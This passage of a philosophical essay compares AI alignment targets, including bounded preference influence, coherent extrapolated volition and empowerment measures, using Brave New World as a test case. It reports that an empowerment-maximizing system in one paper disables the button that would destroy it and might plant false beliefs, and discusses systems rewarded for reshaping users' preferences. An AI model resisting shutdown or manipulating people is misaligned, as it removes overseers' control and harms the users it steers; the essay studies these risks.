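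The paper adds other limits that might help. One requires that people still endorse what happened when they look back on it, but a conditioned Delta would. Another requires that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would block some of the sleep lessons, but hardly the one about how nice it is to be a Beta, which nobody could check. The paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiment, and it deliberately leaves the distance measure, the budget and the baseline for others to choose.

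In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, simulate whole populations in which each person has an assistant that keeps a model of their values. At each step, the model moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's present values, while the assistant's influence pulls the person a fraction α of the way back towards the model. The person also learns from experience, moving a fraction w of the way towards the values that work best in their changing surroundings.

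A simplified case shows how the assistant can hold people back. If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, and we leave out random changes and the influence of friends, these equations imply that people end up a constant distance behind:

distance = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Suppose the surroundings move one unit a year and people close a tenth of the gap each year. Without an assistant, they stay 10 units behind. With an assistant whose α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, they stay 40 units behind. If the assistant fully updated its model each year (λ = 1), they would stay 13 units behind. An assistant with an outdated model of its user therefore works like a mild form of scoring by starting preferences.

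Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants whose influence has a fixed strength risk locking in people's values, and that assistants which adapt are probably better. They also describe "trust traps", in which people keep using an assistant because it matches their present values, even when both the assistant and those values have fallen far behind the world around them. These results come from a mathematical model rather than from observing people, so they don't measure how strongly a real assistant influences its users.

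Their measure of how well people are doing also makes the results hard to apply to Huxley, because it is highest when a person's values exactly fit their surroundings. The World State's citizens would do extremely well on it, since the Controllers set both. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no claim about what is ethically right, and that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary.

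### Which influence is legitimate

People often go to a teacher or therapist to change, and Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main value of an AI tutor or therapy chatbot. Societies also shape preferences deliberately. Kanwal and Tran note that schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and that health services consider it legitimate to try to change people's wish to smoke. Preventing AI systems from having any such influence would make them much less useful.

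AI influence can also undo the kind of harm Bob suffered. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would probably approve. But a system that went by these people's starting preferences might have had reason to leave their beliefs alone or even encourage them, and under the unanimity rule a committed conspiracy theorist could have vetoed the conversation.

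As with the government programme in Nussbaum's Indian village, this seems acceptable because of how it works. A measure of distance would give a good argument and a sleep lesson the same score if they moved someone's preferences equally far and equally fast. Designers could try to specify acceptable methods, such as giving people true information and reasons they are free to reject. This would rule out shocks, sleep lessons and the anxiety that made Charlie drink more. But a system can still steer people a long way by choosing which true things to mention.

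Consent also matters. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model lets people score events but not, directly, being changed, and they suggest that a better model would allow both. Such a model might distinguish two cases that have identical scores in the current one. Diana could say that she hates being nudged but is happy for her trainer to turn her into someone who enjoys exercise, and Bob could say that he doesn't want anyone to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. For adults who formed their views in reasonable conditions, this would improve on all four rules.

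It works less well for children, who can't give informed consent to their education, and it doesn't work for the Delta. If a system asked whether she wanted to become someone who likes books, she would say no, because the nurses conditioned her to hate them. Anyone who thinks she should have the chance to read will have to argue for it without relying on any of her preferences, whether her current ones, her original ones, or the ones she would have had if the system had left her alone.

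## Aiming at what people would want after reflection

The nurses conditioned the Delta to hate books, so a system that follows her current preferences has no reason to teach her to read. But people often change their minds when they learn more or think for longer. Designers could therefore aim to satisfy *idealized preferences*, which are what a person would want with more knowledge, clearer thought and time to reflect. If the Delta would reject her conditioning once she understood it, a system with this aim would have no reason to preserve it.

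### What an assistant could aim at

"Doing what people want" can mean several things. Suppose a Beta has had a bad day and asks her AI assistant for soma.

| What the assistant aims at | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Gives her exactly the amount she names, even if she misspeaks and names a dangerous one |
| Her intentions | Gives her a safe dose that will cheer her up |
| The preferences her behaviour reveals | Keeps soma in stock, because she takes it whenever she is sad |
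| Her informed preferences | Works out whether she would still want it if she knew what it did to her and what else might help |
| Her interests | May refuse, since heavy use shortens lives in the novel |
| Her society's values | Hands it over, because everyone she knows approves of soma |

The options in the first three rows leave her wants as the dormitories made them. Behaviour is ambiguous evidence, because many different preferences would lead to the same choices. She may love soma, or she may dread being the only sober person at the party. Aiming at her interests avoids these problems, and people agree fairly widely that health, safety and education are good for almost anyone. But somebody else then decides what is good for her. Informed preferences look like a good compromise, because she can be mistaken about what she wants but the standard for correcting her is still her own.

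Philosophers had already developed this idea as a theory of what is good for a person. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) starts with ordinary changes of mind. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass when he learns that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case the later desire seems better because of the new information. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article that criticizes such theories, describes them as based on what a person's fully informed self, her "Ideal Advisor", would have her pursue.

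The philosopher Peter Railton's version asks what the informed self would want the actual, less informed person to want. An informed Delta might love books and still not want anyone to push them on her actual self, who panics at the sight of one. She might ask for somebody to undo the conditioning first.

However, someone who knows every fact about cruelty may still enjoy it, because facts about the world don't obviously determine what anyone should want for its own sake.

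### Extrapolating humankind

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a larger version of this target for a superintelligence. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A because he asked for it wouldn't really help him.

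For harder questions, the machine would work from a detailed model of a person's mind and predict how it would develop. Yudkowsky's definition covers our wishes under four changes:

- *If we knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky includes thinking more intelligently here too.
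- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The machine predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
- *If we had grown up farther together.* The prediction includes people's influence on one another, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

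Under two further clauses, the machine should count only the desires a person would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction of what someone would want after reflection. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

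The machine then looks for wishes on which people's volitions agree, giving more weight to strong and settled ones. Yudkowsky says that a muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, though he gives no formula. Steering humanity towards one specific future takes much more agreement than ruling out a specific disaster, and wishes predicted at a great distance should have much more power to forbid than to require.

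Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky doubted that they belonged in the starting procedure. If every change needed broad agreement, people might not be able to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better.

Where people's volitions don't agree, the machine should leave the options open. If its predictions become too chaotic, it should put the problem aside, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. The machine might find that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try no more than three other reasonable definitions, because someone who tried sixteen would be picking the result they liked. He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

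Unlike the theories of an individual's good, this is a way to decide what a machine should do for everyone at once. Yudkowsky meant it as a first step, after which people could choose a different arrangement. He prefers to start collectively because a collective decision could later give each person control over their own affairs, but separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules for how they interact.

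### One version of the person does all the scoring

In the notation that Carroll and colleagues use for people who change, an idealized target is a *privileged reward*. Designers pick one cognitive state, θ*, as the correct judge and score every step by it:

r₁(θ*) + r₂(θ*) + … + r_H(θ*).

They cite Yudkowsky's proposal as an example. If θ* is Bob after he has thought carefully about conspiracy theories, converting Bob to them scores badly at every step, however happy he would be afterwards. The rule also works when Bob is already converted, unlike scoring by starting preferences, as long as he would reject the theories on reflection.

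The result depends on the choice of θ*, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a moral choice that mathematics can't settle. The rule can also make people miserable. Suppose the idealized Delta gives +10 to a year with books, and the actual Delta gives it −10. Forcing books on her for ten years scores +100 under the rule, although she would score it −100. Railton's version helps here because it is based on what the informed Delta would want for the Delta as she is.

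Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one, is a harder case. He already knows that poetry may not make him happy, so more information may not change his mind. In Yudkowsky's terms he is muddled, like the person with the banana, because he will want the other life whichever he has. A muddled wish has little influence on what the machine does, so it would probably leave the decision to Derek, whereas a machine with a single fixed θ* would have made it for him.

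### The intended answer to Huxley

Suppose someone today proposes building the World State. The machine predicts what present people would think of the proposal if they understood it, including the oxygen starvation, the sleep lessons and the Controllers' reasons. Most of them would presumably reject it, and ruling out one specific future takes less agreement than choosing one. This is a much better safeguard than surveying the World State's citizens about their satisfaction, because present people have not been conditioned to like it.

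The safeguard depends on whether the machine consults people before or after it shapes them. Yudkowsky wants to avoid a future in which humanity wishes forever that the programmers had done something else, and he writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". The World State's citizens are conditioned to be content and would never scream, so a machine that checked a plan only for later regret would approve the hatcheries. The machine therefore has to rely on the reflective judgment of people who have not been shaped.

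Even people's judgment after reflection could favor a life of pleasure that they don't want now. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines machines that produce bliss. People who use them regularly come to think this bliss is the highest good, because the experience is so rewarding. You currently care about other things more than pleasure, but you learn that using the machine would change your mind too. If your idealized self has tried the machine, reflection leads to something like soma. If it hasn't, designers have left out an experience because they disapprove of its effect, and your idealized self lacks full information.

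One could reply that the idealized self should know about the bliss without having felt it, as a doctor knows about heroin. Most people would accept this for heroin, which has effects that nobody wants. But Carlsmith stipulates that his machine affects the brain much as travel, good food and love do, so it is harder to explain why feeling its bliss would mislead people when those experiences don't.

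### Running it on a Beta

Now suppose the World State already exists, and someone runs Yudkowsky's procedure on a Beta who likes her life.

The machine first adds knowledge to the Beta's present mind. She learns how the dormitories work, but the Director's students already know this and don't mind. Mustapha Mond knows more than almost anyone about what the state has suppressed, and he still defends the state. He is a fictional official with a job to protect, so he isn't much evidence, but his position is coherent. If the Beta could think faster, she might find contradictions in what she learned in her sleep, or she might find better arguments for it.

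The third change could make matters worse. Suppose she has become too fond of one man and is ashamed of it, because she wishes to be the cheerful, unattached person she learned to admire. If she were more the person she wished she were, the fondness would go. The same clause that rids Fred of his hatred of Steve would complete her conditioning. Carlsmith raises the general problem. A desire and a desire not to have it are both just desires, so we need a reason why the second should take priority.

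Growing up farther together doesn't help either, because she would do it among people who had been taught the same lessons. The population's agreement would be strong, clear and predictable, which is what the procedure is meant to find. The people on the islands and the reservations would object, and their objections might count for something. But if they blocked agreement altogether, the machine would take no action or shut down, and the World State would keep running, so shutting down is safe only when the existing situation is acceptable.

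Yudkowsky accepts that the procedure must build on the person as they are. He writes that your volition "cannot reach down like a skyhook" and lift the prediction to better values. He considers this a virtue, because the only judgment available to the machine is human judgment. But the Controllers conditioned the Beta's judgment, so the procedure would reproduce theirs.

The alternative is to start from the mind she would have had without the conditioning, but every child has some upbringing. On the reservation she might have ended up like John, who demands the right to be unhappy. In a modern city she would have become someone else, and there is no reason to expect these versions of her to agree after reflection. If somebody picks the upbringing that leads to the right answer, they have already decided what the right answer is, and the upbringing doesn't help find it.

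The unconditioned woman would also be a stranger to the Beta. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories as the belief that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. Judging the Beta's life by another woman's desires gives up that advantage. One could then just say that knowledge and love are good for the Beta, without imagining a twin who wants them.

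| Where the reflection starts | What probably follows for the Beta | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Her conditioned mind | She keeps her life, perhaps with fewer doubts | The Controllers, through what they taught her |
| The mind she would have had | It depends on the imagined upbringing | Whoever picks the upbringing |
| The minds of people outside the World State | They would probably end the conditioning | Outsiders, without her consent |

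A fourth possibility is to keep her present mind but discount wants that came from a suspect source. Carlsmith considers testing whether a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message. Huxley's conditioning would have, since it could make the lower castes either love flowers or hate them. The test would discount the Delta's horror of books, but also much that people cherish, because a child who grows up in a different town or family usually comes to love that one instead. It also misses messages that change people through their content. So the test gives a reason for suspicion, but somebody still has to decide which suspect wants to keep.

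The Epsilons need a different kind of help, and Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem with infants. A six-month-old has no desire to become an adult, so a machine that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a strange "super-infant". Yudkowsky thinks the majority may decide that some minds must grow into an acceptable starting state before their wishes are extrapolated. Most people today would surely say this of an Epsilon, but most citizens of the World State would say he is fine as he is.

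Nobody in our world is as thoroughly conditioned as a Beta, so a procedure that fails on her could still work tolerably for us. But advertisers, parents and schools have shaped everyone's ideals to some extent. Reflection can correct an ideal shaped this way only where the person still has some other value that conflicts with it.

### No single way to reflect

Carlsmith's main objection applies to ordinary people too. If a person's values were written in one place, like a program's instruction to maximize paperclips, designers could add knowledge and intelligence while leaving the values alone. Human beliefs, desires and habits are too tangled together for that. Nobody can check whether the idealization preserved the person's true values, because it is supposed to produce them.

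He looks at three ways of choosing the method:

- Designers could pick one without consulting the person, for example by requiring full information. But information alone doesn't say how much weight to give a strong intuition against an elegant principle, or a calm moment against a passionate one.
- They could use the method the person now favours. People are often torn about this as well, and some would favour a method that protected their illusions.
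- They could use the method that the person would choose after idealization. This is circular, and a bad method can easily pass the test. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing. As Carlsmith puts it, "self-ratification is too cheap".

Huxley's dormitories would pass the third test easily.

The order of reflection can matter even when everyone hears the same arguments. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. A person who reads it early may reason quite differently about everything that follows. In a toy calculation, which is not his, a person's attitude to soma is a number from 0 (never take it) to 100 (always take it), and each argument moves her halfway towards the end it supports. She starts at 50. If she hears the case for soma first, she moves to 75, and the case against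 then brings her down to 37.5. In the opposite order, she moves to 25 and then up to 62.5. If she keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, she ends up swinging between about 33 and 67, depending on which she heard last.

Real people may be steadier than this, since they remember earlier arguments and weigh them together. Carlsmith allows that many methods might converge on similar values. Even if they don't, they may agree about a lot. Hardly any version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him almost whichever version he trusts. Yudkowsky also doesn't mind if several acceptable methods lead to different results, as long as the future is a good place to live.

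This tolerance is reasonable for brick-eating. But thoughtful people already disagree about the value of a pleasant, carefully managed life, as their reactions to bliss without variety or contact with reality suggest. The method could therefore determine the answer to the question that designers hoped to settle through reflection.

One reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay proposes taking small steps, with the person approving each one before the next. That would prevent sudden conversions and let people correct obvious problems, such as exhaustion or fear of an attack, before they tackled harder questions. But a long series of acceptable steps can still lead somewhere the person would have refused to go at the start, and people would have to agree on whether that counted as growth.

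### Can one person judge every life?

Full information has another problem besides the choice of method. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) gives examples of stark choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever we choose, we will come to value some of the activities in that life. She asks how we are to compare the loves, hates, pleasures and pains we would have as the different people we would become.

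An ideal advisor seems to need to know each life from the inside, but some lives can't be known that way by someone who also knows the others. The Beta's ease comes partly from never having loved one person and lost them. An advisor who remembered such a loss could imagine the Beta's life but couldn't live it as she does, and an advisor who forgot the loss could no longer compare the two lives. Living the lives in turn doesn't help unless someone can then weigh the reports from each, and that person's own character will affect the judgment.

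This may ask too much of the advisor. People often choose sensibly between careers without having lived both, by talking to others and trying things out. For a decision about soma, an advisor who understood the main effects might be good enough. The objection is more serious for a superintelligence that would use the result to arrange everyone's lives.

Norlin reports another of Rosati's arguments, that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. It is unclear why the Beta should care what a woman with vastly more knowledge would want. Beaulieu's (1997) thesis summarizes a related objection from Rosati, that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, although people may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that the theories can count personal ideals among a person's motives. This is a good reply for someone who wants to become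 braver or kinder, but it is less convincing for the Beta, because sleep-teaching gave her her ideals along with her other motives.

### When a machine does the reflecting

Yudkowsky's machine would predict what people would want after reflection without having them reflect. He doesn't want it to argue with humanity or even display its reasoning, because people might stop working out their own philosophies and ask the machine instead. He wants it to "shut up and help". The machine would then avoid persuading anyone, but people also couldn't examine its reasoning about what they would want.

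A chatbot could instead talk people through their values. It would choose which facts to mention, which objections to raise and when to stop. The toy calculation shows how much the order alone could matter. Chatbots are already more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. If engineers trained one on whether people endorsed their conclusions afterwards, they would again be rewarding it for the state of mind it left people in.

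Predicting reflection without conversation doesn't remove the incentive to shape people either. Suppose designers re-estimate a person's idealized preferences at every step. Writing θ*ₜ for the idealized version of whoever the person is at step t, the total score is

r₁(θ*₁) + r₂(θ*₂) + … + r_H(θ*_H).

If a system's influence on people changes what they would later want on reflection, the system can raise its later scores by giving people ideals that are easy to satisfy. The World State's conditioning does this, since it shapes ideals as well as cravings.

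Designers could remove this incentive by always using θ*₁, the estimate made at the beginning. That brings back some preference lock-in, but a milder form, because the estimate already includes the changes that the machine could foresee. The machine would still ignore a discovery that nobody could predict, unless the original estimate included an instruction to leave room for such discoveries, as Yudkowsky's does.

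More ambitious predictions are also harder to check. A language model could predict that Fred will ask for box B when he learns where the diamond is, and someone could check by opening the boxes. Nobody can check a prediction about what Fred would believe after another thousand years of learning. A system rewarded for pleasing its designers might learn to predict that humanity would eventually agree with them.

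### Overruling people for their own good

A government that claims to know what its citizens really want can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger and says that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept that answer, because they are too bad at predicting others and too fond of interfering.

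Yudkowsky makes an exception for a machine partly because he thinks a wish-granting genie that simply obeyed Fred could kill him. The machine's caution would then have to come from its rules, such as giving less force to predictions that Fred can't understand. In Yudkowsky's example, our very distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That would be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

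Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This larger self can't explain why, except that it is a bit like happiness. The present Carlsmith could instead have a world of puppies playing in the grass, which he knows he would like, but his larger self tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky's rule sensibly favours the puppies, though it lets the larger self veto them if the warning is strong enough.

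The same caution could allow a great deal of harm to minorities. Yudkowsky admits that, as he defines the procedure, 80% of people might turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He won't write a list of rights into it, because the programmers would get some of them wrong and impose their own morality on everyone. His safeguard is the Last Judge, who could switch the machine off.

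Yudkowsky expects even a good future to shock people, so it is hard to know when the judge should use the switch. A judge in 1800 who rejected every shocking future would have ruled out changes that most people now count as progress. But a judge who had learned to distrust their own shock might approve the hatcheries, especially after reading a well-written defence by Mond.

What people would want after reflection is safer as a check on an AI system than as its target. The system could keep serving ordinary requests and, before trying to change people, predict whether they would object if they understood what it was doing. This prediction is short, and the system can often tell people what it plans to do and wait for their answer instead. The check would stop a chatbot from quietly lowering a lonely user's hopes of friendship, but not if the user had already come to approve of the change.

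Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person is free to ignore. A friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be a Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend could then reject it. On this view, finding out what you would want is useful, but you still have to choose what to become. Someone with a reasonable range of choices and some practice at making them could do well with such an adviser. The Beta probably could not, because her conditioning would lead her to pity an ideal self who had read *Othello* and offer her soma.

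## Aiming at autonomy and people's power to choose

Designers could also consider what the Delta is able to do, rather than what she prefers. Her terror of books limits what she can do whether or not she minds. On this approach, an AI system should protect people's power to choose and leave it up to them how contented they are with the result.

### Counting open doors

The best-developed measure of this power is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots. Their slogan for it is to "keep your options open". Formally, empowerment is the largest possible *mutual information* between a person's actions, A, and the states that follow, S:

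E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about what will happen, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what the person did. The difference is how much the action determines the outcome. The maximum is over every way the person might choose among their actions. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

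Suppose a woman can open any of four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to open any of them, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which room she will enter, so H(S) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the observer knows which door she opened, no uncertainty remains. Her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits, because no other way of choosing would give more. If two of the doors led to the same room, her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a lottery decided which room she entered, her empowerment would be zero, however many doors there were.

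This measure avoids most of the bad outcomes that a happiness score allows. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a dead agent has zero empowerment, because nothing it might do makes any difference. Someone lying still with electrodes in their brain would score close to zero, as would a citizen on a long soma holiday. The measure counts only differences that the agent can perceive, so ignorance lowers the score and education can raise it. The Controllers would therefore lower citizens' scores by starving embryos of oxygen and suppressing old books.

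### Why power might serve any goal

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". Nearly every long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, knowledge, money and influence. An AI system that gave these to a composer, a missionary and a mountaineer would help all three without having to find out what each one wanted. It would also keep helping them if they changed their minds, so designers wouldn't have to lock in anyone's current wants.

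A happiness target lacks this advantage, since an optimizer could meet it by making people docile and blissful with very little empowerment. Cannell also thinks his empowerment target would work better under strong optimization than other imperfect measures, because agents with different final goals have more similar best plans the further ahead they plan.

That is plausible for the early part of a long plan, when everyone is gathering resources, but eventually people spend them. A man with £1,000 could visit Rome, learn to sail or buy a piano. Once he buys the piano, he loses most of those options, so by this measure he is worse off than before. A commenter on the essay objects that an AI system with this aim would aim for him to accumulate resources without spending them, and to want to do so. Cannell agrees that a long-term view favours saving over spending. He suggests using learned human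 values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, hence the "almost" in his title. This concedes a lot, since people enjoy their lives in the short term.

The commenter's second point is closer to Huxley. Suppose an AI system makes a man hungrier for power, and he then gets better at acquiring it. His empowerment has increased, but the system has changed who he is. Cannell answers that it would be easier for a very capable system to produce wealth for the man than to brainwash him into producing it. He also expects that any changes it made to people's minds would probably be in their long-term interest. The first answer depends on which option is easier, like the official's choice between supplying a good and changing who wants it, and brainwashing could turn out to be easier. The second assumes that whatever makes people more powerful is good for them. Unlike Mond, who makes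 people want less than they could have, this system might make them want more than they would have chosen to want.

### Assistants trained to empower people

Researchers have built assistants on this principle, though so far for small tasks. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, believed their assistant was the first to use the idea successfully with real people. They wanted to avoid guessing what a person is trying to do, because a wrong guess can be worse than no help. In their example, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly guesses B opens only B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small to walk through, and D shut because D leads to the same place as C.

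They compared the two approaches in a simulation where a person was trapped by heavy blocks in the middle of a grid and only the assistant could move the blocks. The assistant that guessed the person's goal succeeded in every trial when it had two candidate goals, one of them right, and in half the trials when it treated every square as a possible goal. It sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted, and the person then stood beside the block forever, giving no further clue. The empowering assistant never guessed and succeeded every time, but the person took 4.8 steps on average to arrive, compared with 2.6 when the assistant guessed correctly between two goals.

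Du and colleagues tested their assistant with real people using a video game in which players try to land a spacecraft that is very hard to control. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so they measured how widely the craft's final positions varied after random actions. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players landed it significantly more often.

That shortcut works poorly in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a way to learn the measure from experience and tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the most cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91 points with an assistant trained this way, 69 with one that acted at random, and 5 with one that used the shortcut.

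Myers and colleagues also proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, a high empowerment score guarantees the person a minimum average reward. Specifically, the square root of the score is at most a constant times that reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, but real goals cluster, and an assistant could give people many options that nobody wants. They did not test their method with real people.

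Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often start well, then make a wrong assumption and produce a long passage that the programmer has to fix. The researchers reasoned that when a programmer's next words are predictable, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. They trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

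The rule selects the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Multiplying them in turn gives cumulative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Ellis and colleagues tested this with 18 people, who compared it with an ordinary assistant limited to short suggestions. Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use the empowering one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the ordinary one, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333. In a separate test with a simulated programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on hard problems by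 an average of 192% over one trained in a more usual way.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn when to stop. It is weaker evidence about people's power, because the study measured what people accepted and preferred, which is satisfaction again. The problems were also short competition puzzles, so the study can't show whether programmers would keep their skills over years of use.

Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to assistants that act on their own whenever they can predict what a person would do. That seems harmless for routine code, but a Beta in Brave New World is predictable about nearly everything. An assistant that took every action it could predict might book her helicopter, choose her partner and hand her the soma, and under this rule none of that would count as taking anything important from her.

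### The citizen who only ever opens one door

Suppose the woman in the hallway is a Beta whom sleep lessons have taught to want only the first room. All four doors are still unlocked, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues say that the measure concerns what an agent could do in principle, which in general differs from what it does. This hardly matters for a robot in a maze, but it means that a government could condition people's wants, unlock every door once nobody wished to leave, and get a perfect score. A World State with clever citizens and well-stocked libraries would also score very high, even if it slightly adjusted what those citizens wanted.

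Myers and colleagues use a different version, *effective empowerment*, which is calculated from how the person actually behaves instead of the best possible way of choosing. If the Beta always opens the first door, an observer learns nothing new from her choice, and she scores zero. If she opens it 97 times in 100 and each of the others once, she scores about 0.24 bits. Conditioning lowers this score, though it did not lower any of the satisfaction measures. But settled preferences lower it too. A woman who has tried all four rooms and settled on the first also scores zero, while one who chooses at random scores 2 bits. A system that raised effective empowerment by changing people would therefore make their choices less predictable.

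A third version comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a theoretical paper that draws on Amartya Sen's work on what people are able to do and be. They consider every goal a person might have. For each goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they had it, reduced a little for any delay. A person's power is then

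log₂ Σ C(g)²,

with the sum running over all the goals. Four goals that she could certainly achieve give 2 bits, as before. Four goals with only an even chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0, because the squaring favours goals that people can count on.

This version would detect Huxley's conditioning when it creates fears that would stop people from acting on a want, but not when it prevents the want from forming. A Delta who somehow came to want to read would still panic at the sight of a book, so her chance of achieving that goal is low and she loses power. But a Beta who has learned not to care about the other three rooms loses no power, because she would walk into one if she wanted to.

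| The woman in the hallway | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Is the want her own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried all four rooms and settled on the first | 2 bits | 0 | Yes |
| Conditioned from birth to want only the first | 2 bits | 0 | No |
| Chooses by lottery | 2 bits | 2 bits | She has no settled want |
| Wants the second, but only the first is unlocked | 0 | 0 | Yes |

### Being the author of one's wants

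The first two women in the table get identical scores but differ in how they came to want the first room. *Autonomy* here means being, at least partly, the author of one's own wants. Considering autonomy means taking into account how a person came to have her wants and what she could still do about them.

Every child is shaped by some upbringing, so authorship of one's own life has to come in degrees. A sensible test of an upbringing is whether it leaves the child able to revise what she was taught. A daughter whose parents teach her to argue may argue against them. She will meet people who live differently, and she can try their way of life and come back. The World State removes each of these possibilities.

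Designers could try to build some of this into the measure. Carroll and colleagues' model of a changing person separates the state of the world from the state of the person, and a score could count both the rooms a woman can reach and the kinds of person she could become through her own actions. The Beta could enter four rooms but would be the same person after visiting any of them. Access to an addictive drug would also add a kind of person someone could become, so the score would have to account for the addict having fewer choices afterwards. All this requires a reliable model of how people's wants develop, which the rules for limiting influence also required but lacked.

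Authorship is easier to judge by hand. If a user has slowly come to prefer a chatbot's company to her friends', we can ask her whether she knows how it encouraged her, whether she has spent a month without it, and whether she can give her own reasons for the preference. Her answers wouldn't yield a score, so a machine couldn't easily maximize them, which may be an advantage.

### What a system scored on power would do

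A standard objection to maximizing people's options is that having too many makes them worse off. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly addresses this because it allows for mistakes. Suppose that someone with a goal is ten times as likely to pick the option that meets it as each of the others. With *k* options, the chance of picking correctly is 10/(*k* + 9), which falls as *k* grows.

| Options | Chance of getting the one they want | Power in bits |
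|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.73 |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.52 |

Nine options give the most power here, whereas by Klyubin's measure fifty or five hundred would be better. The correction accounts for confusion but not for other ways that options can hurt people. For example, once a shop may ask its staff to work on Sundays, those who don't want to have to refuse and explain why. In *Brave New World*, Mond also claims that extra leisure only made the Irish miserable.

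Heitzig and Potham also combine different people's power so that the weakest count most. With their inequality setting at its simplest value, two people with 2 bits of power each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the score falls to about −0.1, although the total is the same. This scoring would count heavily against a society where ten Controllers make the decisions and Epsilons operate lifts.

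Other consequences are less comfortable. If an assistant's help gives people some of their power, losing the assistant takes that power away. So in one of the paper's simple cases, the system usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another where the truth would make them cooperate badly. They suggest penalizing differences between people's beliefs and the system's.

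Dependence is a problem for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that one assistant teaches a man skills, so that he can bring about eight outcomes with its help (3 bits) and four without it (2 bits). Another does everything for him, so that he can bring about sixteen outcomes with it (4 bits) and only one without it (0 bits). If the designers assume that the assistant will always be there, the second scores higher. Heitzig and Potham propose making the system assume that it may fail. If we simply average the bits, the first scores higher once the chance of failure exceeds one in three. Under their more cautious formula, with its settings for aversion to risk and inequality each at 1, the first scores higher once the chance exceeds one in thirteen. The remedy therefore works only if designers choose a high enough chance of failure or a cautious enough formula.

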